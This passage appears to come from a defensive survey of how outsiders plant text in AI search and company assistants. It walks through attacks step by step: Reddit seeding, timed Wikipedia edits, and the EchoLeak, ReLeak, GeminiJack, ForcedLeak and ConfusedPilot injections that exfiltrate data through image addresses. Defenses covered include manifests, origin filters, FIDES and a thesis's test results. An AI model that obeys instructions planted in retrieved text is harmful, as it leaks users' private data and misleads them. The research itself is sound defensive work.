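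The barrier is how hard it is to publish on a site, but an attacker also needs the page to appear in search results. The scheme puts personal sites and comments on popular Reddit threads at the same level because both have a low barrier. However, a new site has little chance of appearing in search results, while a comment on a popular thread appears there at once. The scheme also gives a whole publisher one level, although some newspapers rent out sections of their sites. The authors acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper differ in how hard they are to publish.

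### When the party is the one writing

*VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) classified political sources by how hard it is for a candidate or party to publish or change the text. It used the citations that four AI search systems, two from OpenAI and two versions of xAI's Grok, gave when answering 25 voting-advice questions during the Japanese election campaign of February 2026.

News media were the largest group, at 46% to 61% of citations depending on the system. Sites published by the parties and other interested groups made up 25% to 44%, and user-generated platforms up to 22%. Independent institutions such as government agencies made up only 1% to 3%. In Google results for questions about the 2024 American presidential election, independent institutions made up 39%, and self-published and user-generated pages about 5% each. That comparison mixes two countries, two years and two kinds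 of question, so it can't show that AI search prefers sources that are easy to publish on, and the paper presents it only as a description.

Mochizuki and colleagues treat a political party's website as a primary source, while Zhang and Xiao treat it as an easy channel for attackers. Both are right, because they have different attackers in mind. An outsider would have to break into the site to change it, but the party can rewrite it at any time. The site is the best source for "What is this party's policy on nuclear power?" but an advertisement when the question is "Which party should I vote for?"

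Zhang and Xiao also measured, for each Japanese policy issue, the share of all cited pages that appeared on every day of the sample. It was between 3% and 9%, compared with 14% to 22% for domains. The American search results showed a similar pattern, in which some pages about the nominees lasted but none on recent news did. If an attacker targets a single page on a news topic, that page is therefore likely to stop appearing within days. Targeting a site is more reliable, which may be why altering more of a subreddit helped in the Cornell tests on STORM.

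### Wikis

An attacker on Reddit can add a comment but can't change what others wrote, while an attacker on a wiki can rewrite the article itself, delete a correction or replace a citation. Wikis also keep unusually good provenance records for the open web. The page history shows which account made each change and when, and anyone can use it to restore an earlier version. Retrieval systems rarely use that history and usually treat the article as a single page from wikipedia.org.

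The Cornell experiments provide little evidence about this. The software always added text at the end and never altered existing sentences. Wikipedia was also one of five smaller platforms that together supplied less than 2% of the addresses each agent retrieved. Encyclopedic questions would presumably bring up Wikipedia far more often than questions about brunch.

How long a bad edit lasts depends mostly on how obvious it is. Software and volunteers undo obvious vandalism quickly, often within minutes. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied hoax articles on English Wikipedia and found that volunteers detect most of them quickly, while a small number survive for a long time and collect links from other websites. Zhang and colleagues cite an extreme case, the Zhemao hoaxes, named after an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of invented articles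 on Russian history. Nobody noticed for more than ten years, until 2022. Her articles were fluent and dull, and few readers knew enough to object. Anyone can now use a language model to write in that style for free.

A quick correction protects readers of the live page, but not a system that copied the page before the correction. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this gap. Wikipedia publishes full copies of itself on a predictable schedule, and developers train models on those copies. An attacker who works out when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand. Even if volunteers soon revert the edit, it stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody took countermeasures.

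This attack was studied for training data, but the timing works the same way for retrieval, because many RAG systems search a stored copy of Wikipedia. If the operator replaces the copy once a month, a false sentence that was on the live site for ten minutes can stay in the system's answers for a month. A simple fix is to use the page history to select the latest version that has stood for a week, which leaves the copy a week behind.

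A search engine's index is also a copy, updated on a less predictable schedule. An edit that volunteers revert within minutes usually won't enter the index, but if it does, it can keep appearing in search results until the engine visits the page again.

### Reported cases

The best-documented real campaign took place on r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, two subjects in which companies sell loosely regulated products. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that they did this because sellers were posting there to get into AI search engines' answers. Jacobs, in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, adds that the subreddit still allows these subjects in weekly discussion threads.

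According to the moderators, the posts rarely look like advertising. Someone asks a broad question that people have strong opinions about, the thread fills with replies, and some of them mention brands in a way that seems natural. The accounts have ordinary posting histories, and some belong to real people whom companies pay.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a case from the same moderators. A user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. Once the thread had replies, the user edited the original post to add a link to the app. The moderators believe the app's makers wrote the post, and they deleted it. A check on the thread's age or popularity would have favored the link, and only a record of individual edits would have shown that the user added it after the replies that made the thread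 popular.

Zhang and colleagues write that subreddits changed their moderation after an early version of their paper became public. The paper may have had little effect on r/biohackers, which made its change before 404 Media covered the study in mid-June and whose moderators attributed it to the spam they were seeing. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and adds no independent evidence.

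*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment by OtterlyAI, a company that sells software for tracking brands in AI search. The company built four subreddits and supplied the engagement itself. Reddit later removed all four for content manipulation, along with 240 posts. By the company's count, AI systems had cited them 474 times. Nobody outside the company has checked that number, and a citation doesn't mean that the answer was wrong. Still, a marketing company has little reason to advertise that Reddit banned it, and the case shows that manipulated pages reached AI products before Reddit removed them.

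Stealth marketing on Reddit has become common enough for the company to respond. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes Reddit's fight against brands that market covertly on the site so that chatbots will mention them. OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet both pay to use Reddit's content, including any posts these marketers get onto the site.

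### What moderation does to the odds

A moderator who deletes a planted comment before a search engine indexes it ends the attack. To include this, the calculation needs one more factor:

P(named) = P(survives until indexed) × P(exposure | survives) × P(named | exposure)

No moderator saw the planted text in the Cornell experiments, so the first factor, the chance that the text survives moderation, was 1. If half of such comments survived (an invented figure), Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 15%. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each comment had a 20% chance of surviving and the attempts were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten survived. Real attempts aren't independent, because moderators who have deleted a brand name will look out for it and can ban the accounts.

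The survival rate probably varies greatly between communities. Zhang and colleagues cite a Reddit study by Corsi and colleagues, which found that well-organized communities moderate misinformation much more than others, while some others consistently upvote it. The form of the text matters too, because a long advertisement is easy to spot, but a dozen words recommending a restaurant look like an ordinary comment on a food forum. Jacobs quotes an r/biohackers moderator who saw a real risk of punishing members who meant no harm.

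MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's AI tools cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. These figures describe what people see on Reddit and include only what the tools recognize. Neither gives the share of planted comments that stay up long enough for a search engine to copy them.

Outside researchers can't easily measure that share, because they would have to plant false recommendations in live communities. Reddit could estimate part of it from its own records. For each promotional comment that moderators have removed, it knows when the comment went up, when it came down and which crawlers fetched the page in between. The estimate would not include comments that nobody caught.

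## How does text from outsiders get into a company assistant's knowledge base?

Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini Enterprise answer employees' questions from the company's own material, which can include mailboxes, calendars, shared drives, chat, support tickets and web pages that the company copies on a schedule. Outsiders can write to several of these sources without an account, because an inbox or a contact form exists to receive text from strangers. The material is therefore less closed than the store that Zhang and colleagues contrast with the open web. A forum moderator may delete a planted comment before a search engine copies it, but a company's inbox has no moderator.

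The label "internal" therefore indicates where a text is stored but little about who wrote it. A rule that trusts everything in the company's systems trusts a stranger's email as much as the finance director's budget.

### Who can write to each source

The table describes common setups. Administrators can tighten most of them.

| Source | Who can write to it | Does anyone approve the text? | Does the user see it before the assistant does? |
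|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | anyone with the address | no, only an automatic spam filter | often not, since the assistant can use unread mail |
| Calendar | anyone who can send an invitation | no | perhaps the title, rarely the full description |
| Shared drive | employees, and outsiders who share a file with one | no | not necessarily |
| Customer records | staff, and visitors who fill in a web form | usually not | often not, if staff ask the assistant to go through new entries |
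| Support tickets | customers, sometimes anyone | no | often not, if the assistant sorts the queue |
| Chat | employees and invited guests | no | only in channels the user follows |
| Copied web pages | whoever can edit the site | someone approved the site once, but not its later edits | rarely |

Anyone outside an organization can easily send it an email, a calendar invitation or a file, according to Tenable's *Why Google's Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks*. In January 2026 the security firm Miggo showed that text in a calendar invitation could steer Gemini's responses, according to RootShell's *Google Gemini Calendar Prompt Injection* (2026). SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* mentions a flaw in Slack's AI assistant, found by the firm PromptArmor, that could have helped an insider phish colleagues.

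The last column matters because older email attacks worked only if someone opened the message and believed it. An assistant that retrieves unread mail removes that step. A spam filter is a poor substitute for a person's judgment because it looks for junk and malware, which a plainly worded business message doesn't contain.

In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that also carried hidden text aimed at the AI assistant that summarizes the inbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the sample looked like internal mail. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same mailbox, it came from a public-sector domain, and it had a trusted spam score. An origin check that relied on any of those signals would have given the message more weight. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the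 report gives no success rate, so this is evidence only of attempts.

### EchoLeak: an email next to private files

Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which ran in four steps:

1. An outsider emails an employee. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions lets the message through because it reads like a request to a human colleague.
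2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieves the email together with private files that the employee is allowed to read.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes private data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request carries the data out.

The attack also got past two other defenses. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The software also loaded images only from an allowlist of domains, which didn't include the attacker's server. It did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given, so the data got out even though the allowlist worked as designed. A wildcard entry for a shared host lets strangers in in a similar way.

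Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on June 11 under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product, but they don't claim that attackers ever used it.

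Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, was less impressed by EchoLeak's novelty and grouped it with similar attacks on a dozen other products. These attacks depend on what he calls a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out, so removing any one of the three stops the theft.

The mail system can identify outside senders when a message arrives, so an origin check could keep outside mail out of any prompt that also holds private files. That rule would have stopped EchoLeak however the email was worded. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of separation, and mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly added an option to keep external communications out of Copilot's answers. They concede that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. Copilot would miss most of the relevant information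 for a sales team whose work consists of outside email.

Blocking the routes by which data left was not enough alone to prevent further attacks. In December 2026 Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), which relays a BleepingComputer report, describes the same entry route, in which an outside email sits unread until the employee asks Copilot something that leads it to the message. In one version the data left through an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed the request along as Teams had done before. The others used a link to a saved file and a piece of code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft closed the three routes on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knows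 of no real attacks that used them.

So an unread email from a stranger could still direct Copilot more than a year after the EchoLeak fix. All three attacks began with an email from outside the company, so excluding such emails from Copilot's answers would presumably have blocked them.

### GeminiJack: a document that nobody opened

The firm Noma Security published GeminiJack, the Gemini Enterprise demonstration described earlier, on December 8, 2025. The attack could arrive in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. An outsider could share the document without triggering a notification, as SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* explains. The attacker also chose when the document would surface by choosing its subject. In Noma's example, a planted document about budgets stayed in the drive until an employee asked Gemini to show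 the company's budgets. The employee got a normal answer, but the document also contained instructions for a second search, and the results of that search were sent out through an image address.

Administrators choose which data sources Gemini Enterprise can search, and the system then has standing access to them for every query, according to Noma's researchers in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. This approval covers a whole source, such as the company's Google Docs, and nobody separately approves a file that later arrives from an unknown account. Like trust in a whole domain, the approval is too broad to account for where each file came from.

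Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related search product, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products. Press accounts differ on whether Noma reported the flaw in May or June 2025, but SC Media reported that the fix was complete by November. Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google hasn't disclosed the technical details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the fix checks where a document came from or only handles instructions in documents more strictly.

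Google confirmed Noma's findings to SecurityWeek, which reported no actual theft and wrote that attackers "could have" exploited the flaw. The "Millions of Users" in the title of Ticong (2025), *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, must therefore be the people an attacker could have targeted.

Checking who owned the file would have helped here. A file owned by an outside account is outside text, even if it appears in an employee's drive, and the drive already records the owner. A stricter rule could also require that someone in the company open the file before the assistant may use it. Either rule is easy to defeat by accident. If an employee copies a supplier's text into a new document, the employee becomes the owner and the record no longer names the supplier.

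### Forms, tickets and customer records

Companies also let outsiders add text directly to their databases. Salesforce, whose software stores customer records for sales teams, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that turns each web form submission into a new sales record. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, the people who fill in these forms typically include website visitors and conference attendees.

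In 2025, Noma used an open form to attack Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, in an attack called ForcedLeak. A visitor put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process new leads, it followed the visitor's instructions as well as the employee's, looked up other customer data and sent it to a domain on Salesforce's allowlist. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the domain's registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Any allowlist has this problem if the registration of a listed domain lapses.

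In April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, published two cases that followed the same pattern. One again began with a public Agentforce lead form, and the agent emailed out the stolen records. A single submission let the researchers extract many customer records, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. The other case used a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, connected to an agent built in Copilot Studio. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that both vendors issued patches.

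The Microsoft flaw, CVE-2026-21520, is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists it as needing no privileges and no action by a user, and gives Microsoft's exploitation status as "Not Exploited". Claw Times, a minor site relaying VentureBeat, says that Microsoft patched the flaw on January 15, 2026, but that Capsule found the patch didn't fully stop data from leaving. It also reports that Salesforce fixed "the specific scenario described" and now asks for human confirmation by default before an agent acts by email. This checks what leaves the system, but an employee who approves an outgoing message still doesn't know that a stranger's form entry prompted it.

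An origin check on customer records has to work at the level of the field, because one record has several authors:

| Field in a sales record | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Contact name, company, description | the visitor |
| Account manager | the software |
| Credit limit | the finance department |
| Call notes | a salesperson, perhaps quoting the visitor |

The label "customer database" is accurate for all four rows, so it can't distinguish between them. When the form handler saves a record, it could also mark which fields the visitor filled in. Call notes are harder to label because a salesperson may paste in part of the visitor's email.

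Outsiders' text can also arrive through support tickets. In June 2025, Cato Networks demonstrated that an outsider could file a ticket containing planted instructions through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* attributes the danger to a new Atlassian interface that connects AI agents to the company's products. When a support employee has an assistant process the ticket, the outsider gains some of that employee's access.

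Some tasks require the assistant to read text from outsiders. Barracuda's examples include hidden instructions in a résumé for a screening tool to give the candidate the top score, and hidden instructions in an invoice email for the assistant to add an urgent change to a supplier's payment details. A recruiter can't exclude outside documents from résumé screening, so an origin label can only mark the text as material to assess, and the system has to keep the model from following instructions in it.

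### ConfusedPilot: a colleague's document

A reliable mark on outside text would have helped against each of these outside attackers, but it does nothing against an employee. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), from the University of Texas at Austin and the company Symmetry Systems, studied that case in *ConfusedPilot*, using Microsoft 365 Copilot with documents in SharePoint.

In one example, Alice is a regional sales manager at an invented clothing company. She writes the genuine quarterly report, which shows rising sales. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, writes a false report that shows falling sales and shares it with her colleagues. Bob, the executive who decides where to expand, asks Copilot how sales are going.

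The false report alone didn't work. Copilot presented both reports with their authors, and Bob could see that they conflicted. The researchers count this as a failed attack, and it is a good argument for showing authors' names to users. (The printed answer is less reassuring on a close reading. It pairs Alice's revenue figures with Eve's percentages and swaps the links to the two reports. The paper doesn't comment on this, and it may be a slip in the write-up.)

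Eve then added a line of instruction to her report, and Copilot answered only from that report. A second line made it leave out the citation. In another version, a line marking the contents as confidential made Copilot refuse to answer, so Bob couldn't get Alice's genuine figures either. Eve only needed to save a document where Copilot would index it, and she needed no rights over Bob's other files.

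The paper reports how long Copilot took to change its answers but not how often the attacks succeeded. The answer changed after 74 seconds with 100 genuine documents on the topic and one planted, and after 336 seconds with 500 genuine and five planted. After Eve deleted her report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds on average, with a citation that led to a missing page. During that time, Bob may save the answer in his own document, which Copilot can later retrieve with Bob as its author.

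RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't describe a fix from Microsoft or a case of a real employee doing this. They suggest screening documents for planted instructions, but admit that even accurate detectors miss some.

A filter that only separates internal from external text would have let Eve's report through, because she is staff. Checking whether the author is responsible for the subject would be more useful. Only regional managers should be able to write to the folder from which the assistant takes sales figures, and a saleswoman's file elsewhere should count for less. A simpler measure is to have ordinary software list the retrieved documents under each answer. Eve could suppress the citation of her report because the model decided what to cite. A planted line couldn't remove a document from a list made by software, and the list would also have shown the hidden email in EchoLeak.

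### The confused deputy

The name ConfusedPilot comes from a computer security problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave it the name of the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote that file. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission to carry out the user's request.

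A deputy, in this sense, is a program that acts for others with authority they lack. It becomes confused when it loses track of whose authority covers which request. In EchoLeak, the deputy is Copilot, its authority is the employee's access to company files, and the request comes from an email whose sender has no access to those files.

The standard fix is to run each request with the rights of whoever made it. Hardy's compiler would open the debugging file with the user's rights, so the attempt to write debugging output to the billing file would fail. Similarly, an assistant would run a request that came from an email with the sender's rights, so a stranger's request for confidential files would return nothing.

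This is hard to do with a language model because the surrounding software can't easily trace an action to the sentence in the prompt that caused it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues consider separate channels for instructions and data, and find that this approach has a drawback too. An employee may well ask an assistant to summarize a report by following the method in a retrieved tutorial, and a system that never follows retrieved instructions would fail at that task.

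The repair also does nothing against plain false content. A false sales figure borrows nobody's authority, so rules on authority have nothing to catch.

### Why read permissions don't solve it

Companies often answer questions about assistant security by pointing to permissions. Microsoft, for example, says Copilot uses only data that the user already has permission to view. This helps keep data from unauthorized readers, but it doesn't address planted text, which depends on who could write to the data.

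Suppose Dana, who pays suppliers, asks the assistant which bank account a supplier uses. The assistant finds three documents:

| Document | May Dana read it? | Who could have written it? | Account given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | yes | 4 people in the legal department | the right one |
| Shared supplier list | yes | all 300 employees | the right one |
| Email in Dana's inbox | yes | anyone | the attacker's |

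The read check correctly passes all three, since the email is addressed to Dana. Stricter permissions wouldn't help. The attacker wants to mislead Dana and gave her read permission by sending her the email, so the attack would work just as well if nobody else could open it.

The difference can be written down. Let readable(u) be the documents that user u may read, and writers(d) the people who could have put text into document d. The people who can influence the assistant's answers to u are then

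influence(u) = the union of writers(d) over every d in readable(u)

If the assistant searches only the contract, 4 people can influence Dana's answer. Adding the supplier list raises that to 300, assuming the lawyers are among the employees, and adding the inbox raises it to everyone with an email account. Anyone who can add text to even one of the searched sources can influence the answer, so careful control of the contract folder achieves little once the inbox is in the same search.

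Read permissions do limit the damage when an attack aims to steal data. A hijacked answer to Dana can leak only what she can read, though that may be far more than she needs. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, drawing on a Fortune article, lists outdated sharing settings, public links and oversized groups as the usual reasons employees have too much access. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, argues there that companies built permission systems for humans, assuming that enough friction would deter curious people, and that AI agents don't get tired. Cleaning up old permissions is worth doing because it reduces what an attacker can take from Dana's account, but it doesn't prevent the bank-account trick.

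In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed a computer security rule that protects what a trusted process writes by forbidding it to read data less trustworthy than itself. Taken literally, the rule would stop an assistant from summarizing an outside email. A milder version lets the assistant read anything but gives each answer the lowest trust level among its sources. An answer to Dana that used the contract and the email would then count as outside text, and so would any document she pasted it into. Payment software could block payments based on such an answer until someone had checked the account number by phone.

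RoyChowdhury and colleagues say the work of managing such labels has kept these systems out of ordinary use, and they know of none that runs inside a language model. The milder rule also causes a problem in a workplace full of email. If nearly every answer draws on at least one outside message, nearly every answer gets the lowest label, and employees will learn to ignore it.

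## How can an organization control what enters its knowledge base?

Trust labels are more useful if an organization keeps outside text away from questions that don't need it. It can limit who may write to the knowledge base, review documents before indexing them, check each file against a list of approved ones, store outside text in a separate index, and filter by origin when a question comes in. The earlier controls take more staff time, but filtering at query time may miss content that indexing has copied into summaries and other derived text.

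### From write access to the query

A company can move suppliers' bank details to a folder that only four people can edit. This protects Dana, who pays suppliers, only if the assistant answers questions about bank accounts from that folder alone.

A reviewer can check each new document before the system indexes it, asking who wrote it, whether that person is responsible for the subject, and whether it replaces an older document. If a file is presented as an amendment to an existing rule, whoever issued the rule needs to confirm it, because the file's own text doesn't prove that the change is authorized. Review is practical for policies, price lists and manuals, but not for thousands of emails a day. For web pages that a company copies on a schedule, the reviewer should approve a version of the page rather than its address. The system can keep using the old copy until someone has reviewed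 the new one.

Software can enforce those approvals with a manifest, a list of approved files and their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character in the file changes. A file may enter if its name and hash both match the list. If only the name matches, someone has changed the file since its approval. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) uses such a manifest for an assistant that answers questions about UK building rules.

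A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody approved. Anyone who can edit the manifest can approve any file, so the manifest needs either tighter write access than the documents it lists or a digital signature. Harmless changes can also keep a file out. For example, saving a PDF again often changes its hash even though the text is the same, and someone then has to register the file again.

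Material that arrives too fast for review can go into a separate index. The assistant would answer "What is our refund policy?" from the reviewed index and "What is this customer complaining about?" from the unreviewed one. A single index with an origin filter also works, but any query that omits the filter can return both kinds of material. The application should choose the index according to the task, because a planted instruction could influence the model's choice.

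### Microsoft's exclusion of external email

Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), a notice to administrators, describes a query-time filter in Purview, the company's data-protection product. When an administrator turns it on, Microsoft 365 Copilot can't cite, summarize, or base answers on email from external or untrusted domains. Employees can still receive and read the messages. According to Microsoft's roadmap, the setting also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

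The setting is off by default, and its public preview began in June 2026. Microsoft has delayed general availability twice, first from July and August 2026 to January and February 2027, and then, in its November 6, 2026 update, to June 2027. The new date is two years after EchoLeak became public. Cato's three ReLeak routes into Copilot were still open during part of the preview, so the setting did not protect companies that kept the default then.

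Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of this setting in preview. The tester turned it on and asked Copilot about a message from Google about payments. Copilot couldn't find the message, although it was still in the inbox. The setting also applies to mail that arrived before the administrator enabled it, so an employee can get different answers to the same question before and after the change.

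Microsoft's software decides what is external by comparing the sender's domain with the domains that the customer has registered as its own. This is simple and hard to talk around, but it draws the line in some awkward places:

- It treats a sister company as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 tenant (its separate account with Microsoft), even when the two tenants have a formal trust arrangement.
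- An employee who forwards a stranger's email becomes its sender, so the stranger's text would presumably pass as internal.
- The exclusion covers email only. Microsoft's notice counts SharePoint and OneDrive as trusted internal sources, although outsiders' text can end up in both.

For companies that rely on outside email, Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the exclusion only to selected accounts, such as executives' accounts. That would protect the people with the most confidential files but not Dana, whose inbox is a good place for an attacker to plant false bank details.

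### Labels for text that does get in

An assistant that reads outside text needs a label that stays with the text through every later step. Biba's security model forbids trusted processes to read less trusted data and less trusted parties to modify more trusted data. These rules keep low-integrity data out of high-integrity results, where integrity means how well something is protected against people who shouldn't be able to change it. Write controls and manifests enforce the rule on modifying, and labels are a milder substitute for the rule on reading.

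*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that tracks such labels while an agent works. The simplest label is "trusted" or "untrusted". A more detailed one lists everyone who could have written the text, and a summary of two texts gets the names from both lists, much like the combined list of writers who could influence Dana's answers. The tool that fetches data can label a whole result or each field of a record separately.

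FIDES gives whatever the model writes the combined label of everything in its prompt, because software can't tell which sentence the model relied on. A policy can then allow consequential actions, such as sending a message, only when the request has a trusted label. With a simple agent, one outside email would block every consequential action that followed. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague:

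1. A tool fetches the emails. FIDES stores them in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a second model to summarize the variable. The second model has no tools, so an instruction in an email can't make it send anything.
3. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The planning model sends that variable to the colleague. It chose the action and the recipient without seeing any outside text, so the policy allows the message.

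Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what an email says. It can then send the second model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer limits the outside text's influence on the plan to one bit, which an organization may decide to accept. I would be careful with this exception, because a false "yes" to a question like "Has this supplier changed its bank account?" is enough for an attacker.

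Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the set. The protection came from the policy checks, since practical attacks worked against every design they tested, including FIDES, when the checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks, 8% more using GPT-4o and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced task performance by 6.3%.

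The paper's policies check only the agent's tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless, which is the largest gap for a question-answering assistant. Dana would still read the attacker's account number, with no warning unless the assistant showed the label beside the answer. FIDES also treats the user's own messages as trusted by default, which is wrong whenever an employee pastes in a supplier's email.

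FIDES follows labels through one task, but a knowledge base keeps derived text for months. Each kind of derived text can lose its label in its own way:

| Derived text | Label it should get | How the label can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | everyone who could have written any of the sources | the software files it under the assistant's or the user's name |
| Embedding | the label of the passage it came from | someone removes or relabels the passage, but the old vector stays in the index |
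| Graph entry | everyone who could have written any document behind it | the software merges several descriptions into one and drops the sources |
| Memory | the label of the whole conversation, with the date | a later conversation uses it as the assistant's own knowledge |

If a document turns out to be false, the operator can also use labels that list source documents to find and clean up every summary and memory that came from it. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia recommends recording where each memory came from and when the assistant saved it, and setting low-trust memories to expire. Kasabji adds that most demonstrations of memory attacks so far have come from researchers, which gives companies some time to prepare.

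### A manifest for building regulations

A master's thesis by He, completed in November 2026 at SWISS UMEF in Geneva, measured what happens when a manifest works on documents but not on the text derived from them. The thesis studied only one system, and its author wrote and reviewed the questions. It still deserves attention because the author registered the main hypotheses before the first attack, tested every combination of defenses and reported the refusals.

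The system tested was LightRAG, open-source software that uses a language model to build a graph of entities and relations from the documents. To answer a question, it puts both retrieved passages and descriptions from the graph into the prompt. The corpus was two official volumes of UK building guidance, split into 850 passages. Each of the 150 test questions had a known answer, usually a measurement such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and a false value for the attacker to plant. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false value, lacked the correct one and wasn't a refusal.

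The thesis tested four attacks, all by someone who can add documents but can't change existing ones:

- **Planted passages.** Each passage repeated the question and stated the false value. With five passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, counting a question if at least two of three runs succeeded. The correct value was missing from about six in ten answers.
- **Planted relations.** These passages attached a competing claim about when a rule applies to an entity that other parts of the guidance also mention. The attack succeeded on 22 questions, although the author had expected it to beat the first one.
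- **False amendments.** In three case studies, an invented 2026 notice changed one value. All 18 answers repeated the new value and presented it as current.
- **Attacks tailored to the defenses.** The author rewrote planted text to get past each defense in turn. None of the versions did better than the planted relations.

The 22% success rate for planted passages is far below the 97% reported for PoisonedRAG, probably in part because this scoring rule is stricter and LightRAG can put up to 20 passages into the prompt. The rule also counted no successes for the false amendments. A typical answer gave the correct stair width, 800 mm, and then explained that an amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The rule did not count this as a success because the correct value appeared in the answer, even though a builder would have used 900 mm.

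There were three defenses. The manifest filter added trust points to a passage's relevance score if its file was on the manifest with the right hash, and subtracted points if the passage came from anywhere else. It also penalized unusual passages. The graph check compared numbers in the graph with a table of official values and deleted relations that contradicted it. The answer check used a separate model to test whether the cited text supported each sentence of the answer, and otherwise told the user to consult the original document. The author ran all eight combinations against the planted relations, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones:

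| Defenses in use | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions correct | Clean questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Manifest and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Manifest and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
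| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | about 26% |

(The last figure is my calculation from the thesis's pooled results.)

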